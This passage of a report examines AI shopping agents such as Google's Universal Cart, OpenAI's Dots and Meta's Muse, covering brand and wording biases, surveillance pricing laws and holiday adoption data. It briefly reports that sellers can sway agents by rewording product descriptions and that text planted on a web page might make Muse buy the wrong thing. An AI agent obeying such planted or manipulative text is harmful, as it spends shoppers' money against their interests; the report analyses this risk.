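*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that AI models chose well-known brands almost every time when products were otherwise identical, but this preference disappeared when quality differed at all. This does shoppers little harm, but it would hurt a new company selling an equally good product.

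The wording of a product's description also affects what agents buy. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying model. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one phone case gained 23.6 points when Gemini was the buying model.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo measured how much a single sentence about a product is worth in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) by raising the product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six kinds of wording each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. At the top of that range, a seller of $100 headphones could charge about $121 and still win half the sales against an identical pair at $100. Some of these sentences, such as "chosen by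 over 10,000 customers," are useful information if they are true, so an agent isn't necessarily wrong to pay more. Many of the models tested were older, such as GPT-4o.

### Stronger and weaker negotiators

Universal Cart doesn't negotiate prices, but later agents might. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. Some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and others on the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent did not seem to notice that they got worse prices.

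A more capable model does not always get the buyer a better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, the more capable buyer in its simulated supply chains, left sellers a larger share of the gains. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), buyers' agents did worse when the seller had a monopoly, whichever model they used.

### Why a shared bias matters more than scattered errors

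In an invented example, a million people each buy one of five kettles, and kettle A is the best for all of them. When they choose on their own, 60% buy A and the rest are spread across the other kettles. When they all use the same agent, it chooses A 80% of the time and kettle B the other 20%, perhaps because B is listed first.

| Kettle | Sales when people choose | Sales when the shared agent chooses |
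| --- | --- | --- |
| A, the best | 600,000 | 800,000 |
| B | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| C, D and E | 100,000 each | 0 |

The agent makes half as many mistakes, and shoppers as a group are better off. But B's sales double even though B is no better than C, D or E, which sell nothing and may leave the market. B's maker could then raise its price. Sellers would also have a strong reason to study the agent's bias, while nobody can profit much from errors that differ from person to person.

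An update could also shift sales suddenly. If it moved the bias from B to C, 200,000 sales would move too. In the 2025 mock shop, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias similarly moved from the bottom row in the preview version to the top row in the official release.

Economists have studied this problem as algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that shared errors can leave everyone worse off even if the shared algorithm is better than each alternative (recounted in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, 2026).

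Competition between agents would help if their biases differed. In the mock shop, Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. But *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences among sources, including brands, were strongly correlated, so switching agents might not help a little-known brand.

### The case for agents

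A person with ten minutes to buy a kettle will probably look at a handful, while an agent can check hundreds of offers without getting tired. Koen Pauwels, a marketing professor, told Marketplace that he wanted a digital twin to look through the Black Friday deals he had no time for. Agents also don't shop to relieve a bad mood, as people sometimes do.

Even biased agents could help shoppers by lowering prices. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a model in which agents' distorted choices lower market prices enough to outweigh the harm to consumers from the agents' mistakes. This could happen, for example, if agents reacted more strongly to price than people do.

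There is less evidence that agents use their advantages well. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) found that agents filled the cart with exactly the right items in only 30% to 57% of trials. Some agents found what the customer wanted but then added other items.

Few studies compare agents directly with people. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) gave people and simulated customers the same shopping tasks. The agents brought up a wider range of products than people usually consider, yet 45% of their choices were duplicates, compared with 23% of people's. The study did not establish whether people or agents made better purchases. CAVEAT had no human shoppers, so a hurried person might have done better or worse than 17.3% in the same marketplaces.

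### What is known about Google's agent

Most of these experiments ran models inside researchers' own software. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to what shoppers use. In September, they asked the Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews (the AI summaries in Search) and ChatGPT 117 real shopping questions, three times each.

Gemini stated a personal preference in 7% of the answers that named a product, compared with 79% for ChatGPT. Its advice changed when the researchers repeated a question. On average, only about 29% of the products named across two answers appeared in both, although different names for the same phone made the overlap look smaller than it was. The researchers did not assess whether the recommendations were good, and they did not test Universal Cart or Tasks.

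It also found that the Gemini app and the version Google sells to developers shared only 14.8% of the websites they cited for the same question. Tests of the developer version therefore can't replace tests of the app.

A decisive test would need Google's cooperation. Researchers could give Gemini's shopping features a few thousand requests that each have one best answer, such as the cheapest delivered kettle of a certain size. For a random half, Google would remove its ads and withhold all advertising data from the agent. Detecting a drop in success from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100 requests in each half. People would get the same requests, with ten minutes for each purchase. For clothes and other matters of taste, shoppers could rate the agent's choice against another product without knowing which one the agent chose.

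The agent would be serving the shopper if it chose as well with advertising as without it, and at least as well as the people did. If advertising made it choose worse or more expensive products, Google's ads would be harming shoppers, and the researchers could measure by how much.

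## Whether shopping data leads to personal prices

The data that could bias an agent's choice of product could also affect the price a shopper sees. No published evidence shows that Google or a shop has used someone's searches, chats or email to raise a price in Universal Cart. But Google's Direct Offers program can already show one shopper a discount that another doesn't get.

### What counts as a personal price

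Surveillance pricing means using data about a person to set the price that person is charged. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) calls it personalized pricing and defines it more narrowly, as using personal data to charge what a company believes an individual is willing to spend.

Shops also vary their prices in more familiar ways. Take a pair of boots with a list price of $100:

- With a coupon, anyone who has the code pays $85.
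- With a loyalty discount, anyone who joins the program pays $85 on the same published terms.
- With dynamic pricing, everyone pays $85 on a quiet Tuesday and $100 on Saturday.

Suppose Google shows one shopper an exclusive offer of $85 for a pair of boots while another sees $100. If the software picked the first shopper at random, the price is not personal. But if it picked them because their questions suggested they were about to give up on the boots, the offer is surveillance pricing, even though it is a discount. In that case, the software has also assessed the other shopper, apparently as someone who didn't need a discount.

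Whether anyone is worse off depends on what the shop would have charged otherwise. In an invented example, a shop used to sell the boots to 100 customers for $90 each. It raises the list price to $100, and the software offers $85 to the 40 customers who seem hesitant. If everyone still buys, the shop takes in $9,400 instead of $9,000, and 60 customers pay $10 more than before. If the list price had always been $100, the same offers would save 40 people $15 each and cost the others nothing, but shoppers would see the same prices on the screen in both cases.

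### The dispute over UCP

Lindsay Owens's post accusing Google of planning to overcharge people had nearly 400,000 views, according to Storyboard18's *Google's AI shopping push sparks consumer backlash over fears of surveillance pricing*. Owens also criticized Direct Offers, quoting a Google executive as saying that it lets retailers "offer custom deals to specific shoppers." The Blaze's *Google's new plan to learn everything about you from your online shopping* quotes Owens as writing that it might show a "high value" customer a 30% coupon instead of a 10% one. That customer would pay $70 instead of $90 for the $100 boots.

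Google replied on X on 12 January. It defended upselling and said that Direct Offers can only lower a price or add a perk such as free shipping, Search Engine Journal reported. It also cited its rule that shops may not show higher prices on Google than on their own sites.

The rule stops a shop from charging $110 in Gemini for boots that cost $100 on its site, but it doesn't stop the shop from charging one person $85 and another $100. The shop in the example would comply for all 100 customers. The rule also gives less protection if the shop's own site shows different prices to different visitors.

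Elizabeth Warren called the practice "plain wrong" in January, according to Gadget Review's *Google's AI Shopping Protocol Sparks "Surveillance Pricing" Fears*. In the February letter, she asked Google whether it or its partners would show people different prices based on their data and, if not, how Google would stop its partners from doing so. She also asked how shops would decide who gets special discounts, and set a deadline of 17 February. Google's FAQ for shops covers some of the letter's questions about data, such as how long Google keeps orders, but doesn't mention personal prices.

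Warren also worried that shops' AI agents, each trying to maximize profit, could push prices up together without any explicit agreement. That would raise prices for everyone and would not require personal data.

The House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry into surveillance pricing in March with letters to Instacart, Uber, Lyft, Expedia and Booking. It did not send one to Google, although Expedia and Booking.com are helping to write UCP's rules for lodging. In September, the committee told the FTC that shoppers often cannot tell whether a price reflects supply and demand or an algorithm's estimate of the most they would pay (House Oversight Committee, 2026).

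### What Google knows and what the shop receives

Google holds far more information about a shopper than it is known to share. The table covers native checkout, in which the shopper pays inside Google.

| Data | Known use by Google | What the shop receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches and questions in AI Mode | Choosing answers, ads and Direct Offers | Nothing in the documented steps |
| Gmail, Photos and Drive | Shaping ads in AI Mode, if the user connects these apps | Nothing in the documented steps |
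| Cards and loyalty memberships in Wallet | Suggesting which card to use | A payment token for the chosen card |
| Items saved in the cart | Price and stock alerts | Its own items, once checkout starts |
| Delivery address | Filling in the checkout form | City, state and ZIP code first, then the full address |
| Past orders through Google | The "My orders" page | Its own orders only |

A shop that doesn't know the shopper therefore has little to base a personal price on. It could vary the price by ZIP code. Google labels its requests, so the shop can also recognize them, but under Google's rule it can't use that to charge more than on its own site. After the sale, the shop has the same customer information it would have from a direct purchase, and it could use that information the next time the person visits.

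The shop knows more if the shopper has linked a store account. Gupta presented linking as a way to keep member prices and free shipping, but it also lets the shop look up the customer's history before it quotes a price. Warren objected to a line in UCP's documentation under which part of this choice "should be hidden in the consent screen shown to the user." Warren took this to mean that people could not easily choose which store data to share. The designers may only have wanted to spare people a long list of technical permissions, but a simpler screen can still make individual permissions harder to refuse.

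Google can produce a personal price without sending anyone's chats to a shop, because its own software decides who sees a Direct Offer. A promise to keep chats away from shops would protect privacy but would not prevent personal prices.

Shoppers also tell Google directly what they are willing to pay. The price tracker asks how much they want to spend, and Gemini's Tasks feature lets them set a spending cap. A shop would find these numbers more useful than a guess based on search history. Google doesn't say that it passes these numbers to shops before they quote a price.

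The FTC suggests that people who want to avoid personal prices could use a private browsing session or a virtual private network, which hides their location. Neither helps much with Google's checkout, because it requires a Google Account with a saved address and card. In *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026), George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that consumers had long been "essentially anonymous when the price is set."

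### What the law allows

The United States has no general federal ban on surveillance pricing. *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (Durbin, 2026) reported that legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026. The new laws differ widely, and the exclusive $85 offer is a useful test case for them.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Would it forbid the $85 offer? |
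| --- | --- | --- |
| Maryland | In force since 1 October | No. It covers only some food sales, restricts mainly higher prices and exempts promotions |
| Connecticut | Takes effect 1 February 2027 | Probably not, if the shop prominently posts the discount and its terms |
| New Jersey | Takes effect 1 August 2027 | Not for boots. For groceries, yes, unless the discount is open to everyone who meets public conditions |
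| New York State bill | Passed in June; governor has until 31 December to sign | Probably yes, if personal data decided who got it |
| New York City bill | Council passed it on 12 November | Depends on whether the discount is "legitimate and transparent" |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed on 19 August | No, but the shop might have to disclose how it set the price |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) compares the three state laws. Connecticut's is the most relevant to Universal Cart because it covers retail in general. It lets sellers offer personal discounts to attract a new customer or sell an extra item, but they must post the discount prominently. A shop might struggle to do that with an offer that appears only in one person's conversation.

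It is also unclear how Connecticut's law would treat Direct Offers. The ban applies only to retailers and delivery services, and only when the business setting the price collected the data, "directly or indirectly." With a Direct Offer, Google has the data and the shop is the seller. Connecticut also requires anyone who raises an advertised price using personal data to say so next to the price, but this rule exempts online discounts.

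New York's bill is stricter. It allows discounts only if they are available to everyone who meets clearly disclosed conditions and do not depend on surveillance of the individual, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). If Governor Kathy Hochul signs it in its current form, Google and its shops may have to change how they target offers in the state. Supporters fear that Hochul will weaken the bill before signing it.

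New York already has a disclosure law, which took effect in November 2025. A federal judge dismissed a lawsuit against it, ruling that states can require such disclosures to prevent deception if the requirements are not too burdensome, according to MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws*.

The New York City bill covers all kinds of retailers and allows fines of up to $1,000 per violation. *New York City bans surveillance pricing* (Berthiaume, 2026) reports that each affected customer or transaction counts as a separate violation, so a shop that charged 500 customers illegal prices could be fined up to $500,000. Seattle has a narrower ban for large grocery retailers. In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis vetoed a broad ban in June.

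The FTC acknowledges that it has no authority to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances. Its proposal treats the practice as potentially deceptive when shoppers expect everyone to see the same price and the seller doesn't tell them otherwise. A seller would have to disclose that the price is personalized, the basis for it, and the types of data used to set it.

The proposal also covers individual discounts, coupons and loyalty incentives, according to *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. If the final version also covers them, a shop that uses Direct Offers might have to tell shoppers which kinds of data led to their discount.

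### What is documented and what people fear

Smalley reported that many people think grocery stores, ride-sharing companies and airlines use surveillance pricing widely, but that public evidence is limited. The known cases show that companies can vary prices between customers, though not always because of personal data:

- Instacart let retailers test different prices on individual shoppers in four cities, according to TechSpot's *FTC warns companies over AI-powered personalized pricing*. If the retailers assigned the prices at random, this was not surveillance pricing.
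- A San Francisco news outlet found that hotel booking sites quoted higher prices for the same New York rooms when a browser appeared to be in San Francisco than when it appeared to be in Phoenix. That is pricing by location, which affects everyone in the area.
- Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by California prosecutors, who accused it of showing different prices in its app depending on whether a customer was inside the store or in the parking lot.

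None of these cases involved Google's cart or UCP. The fear that Gemini will detect that someone is desperate for a product and charge them more is based on what Google could do with its data and on its financial incentives.

Two large UCP partners, Walmart and Target, have denied using personal prices, but Target's denial is narrower. Durbin reported that Walmart's chief executive said the company does not use personal information such as income or shopping history to set prices, and never will. Target said it does not use personal information to raise prices. Like Google's statement about Direct Offers, Target's statement does not rule out personal discounts.

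On 28 October, the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including Walmart, Target, DoorDash and Uber but not Google, to explain how they use personal data in pricing. James (2026) noted in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that this is a study, not a finding that anyone broke the law. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to respond, so the answers should be due around mid-December. The public may not see them soon, since the FTC never released the full report of its previous study of surveillance pricing.

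### An audit that would settle it

Researchers could create pairs of Google accounts with the same location, device and saved card but different histories. For example, they could use one account to ask Gemini and AI Mode about luxury travel and the other to ask about paying off debt. They would then search for the same boots from both accounts at the same moment and record the list price, any Direct Offer, the final total, and the price on the shop's own site for a visitor who isn't signed in.

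Researchers would also need pairs of shoppers with identical histories, because prices can differ due to random tests or a sale that starts between two page loads. If prices differed in 2% of the identical pairs and 5% of the others, detecting that gap reliably would take about 600 pairs of each kind. The researchers would need to vary one trait at a time, including linked store accounts and the price a shopper asks Google to watch for. Otherwise, they might mistake an ordinary member discount for a price based on chats.

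This test would miss a shop that raised its list price for everyone and then gave discounts to hesitant shoppers. To catch that, researchers would need to compare what customers paid before and after a shop joined Direct Offers, using similar shops that had not joined as a control. Shops and Google have those figures, and Google also has records of why its software gave an offer to one person and not another. The FTC could order Google to hand them over, using the same power it used on the nine companies in October.

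## Whether people want an agent to buy for them

Few people let an agent buy for them in the 2026 holiday season. The clearest figures come from the payments company Stripe, where agents' orders were worth about 0.05% of all the payments it had handled over the same days a year earlier. But agents' orders grew very fast, and Meta's Muse, the agent that placed the most, had only launched in September.

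Holiday shopping reports often confuse asking a chatbot what to buy, following its link to a shop, and telling an agent to place the order. Asking for advice is already common. Links from AI tools bring shops less than 1% of their visitors, and orders placed by agents are much rarer still.

### Asking AI for advice

Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. In an earlier survey of more than 2,000 US consumers by the consulting firm Bain, 24% felt comfortable buying with AI and 10% had done it, according to The Paypers' *Bain & Company issues report on consumer trust in AI-driven commerce*.

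Bain has also published a much higher figure, reported by Retail Times, that 64% of US consumers have used AI to complete a purchase or are open to doing so. The wording probably explains most of the gap, since someone can be open to trying an agent one day without trusting one now.

Their caution seems reasonable. This autumn, Visa sent 22 AI agents on 15 shopping trips each to buy a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reported that only 57% ended in a suitable purchase or even suggestion.

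The largest dollar figures come from Salesforce, which estimates how much of the world's online sales AI "influenced" during Cyber Week, the days around Thanksgiving and Black Friday. Salesforce (2025) estimated $67 billion for 2025, or 20% of purchases. It forecast $75.8 billion for 2026, or 21%, according to 金融界's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额3570亿美元* (2026). The 2024 figure was $60 billion, which works out to about 19%.

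This measure has barely moved in two years, though a measure of demand for shopping agents should have jumped in 2026. Salesforce's 2025 total included personalized product recommendations and customer service chats, so it could count someone who never used an AI assistant but bought socks that a shop's website suggested. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports Salesforce's finding that one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI, which is closer to what people usually mean by using AI to shop.

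### Visits from AI tools

Adobe counts visits to US shops' websites that come from links in AI services. Adobe (2026) reported that these visits were 91% higher on Cyber Monday, the Monday after Thanksgiving, than a year earlier. They were up 1,373% over two years, so they grew by about 670% in the first of those years. The growth rate has fallen a lot, as it usually does when the starting figure gets bigger.

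Visits from AI services have also become more valuable. They were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase, up from 17% a year earlier, and brought in 103% more revenue per visit. This fits Andrew Lipsman's view that people who research with AI arrive ready to buy. AI didn't necessarily persuade them, though, because they may have been closer to a decision before they asked.

A Bain analysis in November put AI assistants' share of retailers' web traffic at less than 1%, according to Wahba. If the share was 1% on Cyber Monday and each visit from an AI assistant brought in about twice the usual revenue, those visits produced about 2% of online sales, or roughly $310 million of the day's $15.6 billion. The true figure could be higher, because some people read an AI assistant's advice and then go to the shop without clicking its link.

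### Orders that agents placed

Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2025, Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents, Landymore reported. Stripe handled $40 billion in payments over the same days, so the agents' share was about 0.05%. Agents spent an average of $248 per purchase on Black Friday and the weekend after it. At that average, $20 million is about 80,000 orders.

The comparison is rough. Stripe's total for 2026 was probably higher than $40 billion, which would make the share smaller. But the $40 billion covers all of Stripe's business, while Link, the Stripe wallet that agents use, is available to shoppers only in the US and Canada. As a check, Adobe's figures for US online sales over the same four days in 2026 add up to $41.5 billion, which also gives a share of about 0.05%.

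Link also doesn't cover every agent. Konrad (2026) reports in *Data* that OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet using it for agents' purchases in October. Forter, a company that checks online orders for fraud, found that ChatGPT and Google placed 22% of agents' orders at the shops it works with. If Link handled all the rest and the same split held everywhere, agents spent about $26 million, which is still well under 0.1%.

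Stripe counts only purchases that a user told an agent to complete, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (8 December 2026). Stripe did not say how often the user also approved the final order, so the $20 million doesn't show how many people were willing to let an agent buy unattended. That group must be smaller than the group who bought through an agent.

In early and mid-November, flights and other travel made up more than 40% of agents' spending through Link. Retail rose to 63% of spending on Black Friday, with electronics driving much of the growth. These were not mainly small, routine purchases, so people may be using agents where they save the most work, such as in planning a trip.

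### How orders can rise 197-fold and still be rare

Agents placed 197 times as many orders at Forter's shops as in the 2025 holiday season, according to Forter's *Agentic BFCM 2026* (2026). Forter did not publish the number of orders, but said people and agents together spent $9.9 billion at these shops from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday.

If agents' share of that money was 0.05%, as at Stripe, they would have spent about $5 million. At Forter's average of $218 per agent order, that would be about 23,000 orders, and dividing by 197 gives fewer than 120 orders the year before. Even after such a large increase, people buying for themselves would still have spent 99.95% of the money.

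Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, said on Black Friday that sales through AI agents in its Shop app were about 3.3 times as high as a year earlier. Ehsan (2026) notes in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* that Shopify gave no dollar figure either. Its increase is far smaller than Forter's, perhaps because Shopify started with higher sales or counts agents' sales differently. Without the starting sales figures, neither multiple shows how big the market is.

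Agents' orders at Forter's shops were also larger than people's, averaging $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. A few expensive orders pull the average up. Over the three months to 29 November, 72% of agents' orders were under $200 and 4% were over $1,000. Early users may also have more money to spend than most shoppers, so the average could fall as more people try agents.

### Google's share of agents' orders

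Google placed 2% of the agent orders that Forter counted in the week of Black Friday, and all of Google's orders went through UCP. Muse placed 53%, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%. Over three months, Google's orders averaged $116, much closer to an ordinary purchase than Muse's average of $229.

The 2% is a poor measure of Universal Cart. Shoppers who pay inside Google press the final button themselves, so many people would not call that an agent's order. Someone who transfers the cart and pays on the shop's site probably looks like any other customer to Forter. The fourth-quarter results of Alphabet, Google's parent company, will be the first that could include sales from the cart, because it launched on 15 October and the third quarter ended on 30 September.

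Forter's figures also show that most of the autumn's growth came from agents that operated shops' ordinary web pages and so didn't need shops to build anything for them. In the week of 7 September, 85% of agents' orders went through a protocol such as UCP or OpenAI's equivalent. By the week of Black Friday this had fallen to 20%, and agents placed the other 80% through ordinary web pages. Protocol orders still roughly quadrupled, because agents' orders as a whole grew 16-fold over about the same period.

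### What the companies behind the figures sell

Nearly every company that published holiday figures sells something to shops or agent developers.

| Source | What it counted | What its figures leave out | What it sells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stripe | Purchases by agents that use Link | ChatGPT's purchases, as of October | Payment services for agents and shops |
| Forter | Agents' orders at shops in its network | The number of orders and their total value | Fraud checks for shops |
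| Adobe | Clicks from AI services to US shops | AI's share of all visits | Marketing and analytics software |
| Shopify | Agents' sales through its Shop app | The dollar total | Software for online shops |
| Salesforce | Sales that AI influenced | How many orders an agent placed | AI agents for shops |

This may explain why so many of the figures are growth rates, though it doesn't make them wrong. *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 30 November that agents' spending through Stripe had risen 95% in a week, and that Stripe had not published a dollar total. The $20 million figure, published the next day, made the same weekend look much less impressive.

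### What forecasters expected

Bain forecast in 2025 that agentic commerce would reach $300 billion to $500 billion a year in the US by 2030, or 15% to 25% of online retail sales. The forecast included purchases that autonomous agents "initiate, influence or complete," according to Digital Commerce 360. Bain also made the much bolder prediction that AI would complete up to a quarter of transactions by 2030, which doesn't count purchases that agents only initiate or influence.

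AI would already have reached Bain's range for 2030 if Salesforce's loose measure of influence counted. But if only orders placed by agents count, their share has to rise 300-fold, from about 0.05% to at least 15%, which means more than quadrupling every year for four years.

McKinsey's *The automation curve in agentic commerce* (2026) estimates that agents could "mediate" $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer spending worldwide by 2030. "Mediate" is similarly vague, since it could include an agent comparing kettles for someone who then buys one in a shop.

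Bain also estimates that agents now make 0.4% of the world's online purchases, accounting for 0.2% of their value, Ehsan reported. That is four times the share at Stripe. Bain's figures imply that agents' purchases are about half the average size, while Forter found that agents' orders were more than twice as large as people's. The two companies must be counting different kinds of purchase or different groups of shoppers. Agents' share would still have to nearly triple every year to grow from Bain's 0.2% to 15% by 2030.

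Orders placed by agents have grown much faster than that this year, but from a very low base. The forecasts could still come true, though one good autumn is weak evidence for them.

### Slow start or weak demand

The 2026 figures fit both explanations. FinWave Japan reported that 56% of people who had bought something through an agent with Link did so again, and that 41% of the users over the Black Friday weekend were new. Many of the new users had hardly had time to buy again, but people who try a new technology in its first months tend to be enthusiasts, so later users may not return as often.

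Doubters can point out that ChatGPT was placing orders before Muse arrived, and that few people used it to buy things despite its huge audience. Supporters could answer that ChatGPT's main checkout works only at shops that have adopted OpenAI's protocol, so many shoppers may never have had the chance to use it for something they wanted.

Figures from the 2027 holiday season could settle much of this:

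- **Total spending.** To stay on course for 15% by 2030, agents' spending through Link would have to rise from $20 million to more than $80 million over the same four days. If it only doubled, after a year of better agents and more participating shops, weak demand would be the likelier explanation.
- **Spending where agents are welcome.** Amazon and some other retailers block agents, which holds down the total even if people want to use them. Stripe or Forter could compare agents' share in 2026 and 2027 at shops that admitted them in both years.
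- **People who kept using agents.** Stripe could report how many of those who first bought through an agent in November 2026 were still doing so in November 2027. If most had stopped, the holiday increase was largely curiosity.
- **Purchases without a final approval.** Companies would need to count these separately, because they are what the doubters are most skeptical about.

Google could test demand more directly than anyone else. For shops that offer both native checkout and cart transfer, it could publish how many shoppers choose each button and how many finish the purchase. That would show whether people want a faster checkout, but not whether they want an agent to buy for them. To test that, Google could let a random group of people who use Gemini's Tasks feature turn off the approval step for purchases under, say, $50, and report how many still had it off six months later.

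## How Google's approach compares with Amazon's, OpenAI's, Meta's and Microsoft's

Universal Cart can place orders only at shops that have joined UCP. Meta's Muse agent avoids this limit by operating shops' ordinary websites. OpenAI also has agents that work this way. It launched a wallet for them this autumn, after few people had used its first checkout in ChatGPT. Amazon wants people to shop with its own assistant in its own store. Google's product data and saved payment cards are advantages over these rivals, but they don't help at shops that haven't joined UCP.

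### Three routes to a purchase

An agent using a protocol such as UCP exchanges structured messages with the shop's server. An agent that controls a browser clicks through the shop's website much as a person would. A retailer can also build an assistant into its own store.

Suppose the cheapest suitable kettle is at a small shop that does not use UCP. A protocol agent might find the kettle but could not order it. A browser-driving agent could order it if the shop's website did not block the agent. Amazon's assistant probably wouldn't mention the kettle unless the shop also sold it on Amazon.

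The protocol route requires the most from shops, which must build and maintain a connection and often need the platform's approval. In return, they get orders in a form their systems can check. The route fails mainly when a shop hasn't joined, but a platform can also change its plans after shops have built their connections. Sellers are wary of "zombie integrations" that become obsolete within six months, according to Stripe's *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*. Stripe benefits from this worry because it sells software that supports several protocols, but OpenAI has given shops a reason for it.

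A browser-driving agent needs no special connection. The assistant in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which button to press. The agent can try to buy from almost any shop, but it may misread a page or get stuck when a bank asks the cardholder to confirm a payment.

A shop's bot defenses can also block an agent whose order the shop would welcome. Forter advises shops to recognize agents that identify themselves with signed requests, using Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol or a similar system called Web Bot Auth. So even this route works better if the shop makes some changes.

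A retailer's own assistant has the fewest technical obstacles, because one company controls the catalog, the customer's account and the checkout. It can also reach many people. Alibaba's Qwen assistant had 300 million monthly users on Taobao, the company's shopping site, by May 2026, according to The Next Web. But shoppers who use a retailer's assistant may never hear about a better offer elsewhere.

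| Company | May 2026 | Early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | UCP checkout at selected US shops; Universal Cart announced | Cart in Search and Gemini in the US; Tasks buys on ordinary websites |
| OpenAI | Product search in ChatGPT; shoppers pay in shops' own checkouts or apps | The same, plus Dots agents and a wallet that lets them pay on ordinary websites |
| Meta | Muse not yet released | Muse buys on ordinary websites, but not on Amazon |
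| Amazon | Assistant in its own search bar; lawsuit against Perplexity | The same, plus a block on Muse and talks with Meta |
| Microsoft | Probably checkout in its Copilot assistant | Checkout in Copilot, with no known change |

### OpenAI's change of plan

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025, together with the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard it built with Stripe. US users could buy one item at a time from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, and OpenAI said more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. Shops paid a small fee on each completed purchase.

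According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), the Instant Checkout fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, so a shop that had agreed to the fee could rank above one that had not.

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) explained that the first version had not been flexible enough, so shops could use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. TechRound, citing a report by The Information, said that people researched products in ChatGPT but didn't complete purchases there, and that only a few merchants actively used the checkout.

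Both explanations could be true, because a checkout limited to single items at a few shops would put off even buyers who liked the idea. Retail Insight Network noted at the time that Google already let shoppers put several items in a basket and link loyalty memberships, two features OpenAI had not fully delivered.

ACP remained in use after the change. OpenAI extended it to product feeds and promotions, and retailers including Target, Sephora and Best Buy connected to it. Walmart built an app inside ChatGPT with its own loyalty program and payments, which is close to a retailer's assistant running inside another company's product. Digital Commerce 360 reported in February that Instacart lets people go from a recipe idea to a grocery checkout within ChatGPT.

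Forter still counted purchases through ACP in November, so the protocol handles real orders. Digital Commerce 360 expected in March that ACP would support other kinds of transactions, so those orders may come mostly from newer integrations like these.

OpenAI has also expanded the browser-driving agents it has offered since 2025. On 29 September it launched personal agents called Dots (Bonifacic, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, 2026). On 13 November it added ChatGPT Wallet, which lets Dots make purchases using a payment token instead of the card number. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). OpenAI expects to let users delegate more over time.

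OpenAI first offered the wallet to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. Shops can accept it with their existing payment systems, but their websites must not block agents by accident and their fraud checks must recognize agents' purchases, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Prayoga's *OpenAI Perluas Akses Agen AI Dots ke Pengguna ChatGPT Plus* (2026) reported on 5 December that OpenAI was extending Dots to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. It is unclear whether they also get the wallet.

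Google and OpenAI have ended up with similar products. Gemini's Tasks feature gained the ability to make purchases four days after ChatGPT Wallet launched, and both pay with a token on ordinary websites once the user approves.

### Muse and its transaction fees

Meta released Muse in the US in September 2026 as a personal agent that can check email, manage a calendar, book tables and shop. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse by October, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said shopping is its most common use. Muse soon placed more orders than any other agent in Forter's count, without Meta asking shops to adopt a protocol.

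Muse can pay with Stripe's Link wallet. Meta says that secure storage holds passwords and payment methods so that Muse can use them without seeing them. If this works as described, text planted on a web page could not make Muse reveal a card number, although it might still cause Muse to buy the wrong thing.

Muse is free to use, though agents cost more to run than chatbots. Landymore reported that Meta hopes to cover the cost with transaction fees on the purchases Muse makes. Neither the rate nor who would pay the fees is known.

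Meta's fees can't be bringing in much yet. If it had earned 3% on all of the $20 million that agents spent through Stripe over the Black Friday weekend, it would have made $600,000, or about 6 cents for each person who had set up Muse by October. The real figure is probably lower, because other agents use Link too.

A transaction fee also creates a different conflict of interest from Google's. Google earns money from clicks on ads, while Meta would earn its fee only when Muse completes a purchase, so Meta would have a reason to make Muse buy more often. If some shops paid higher fees, Meta would also have a reason to steer purchases toward them, but there is no evidence that Muse does this.

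### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

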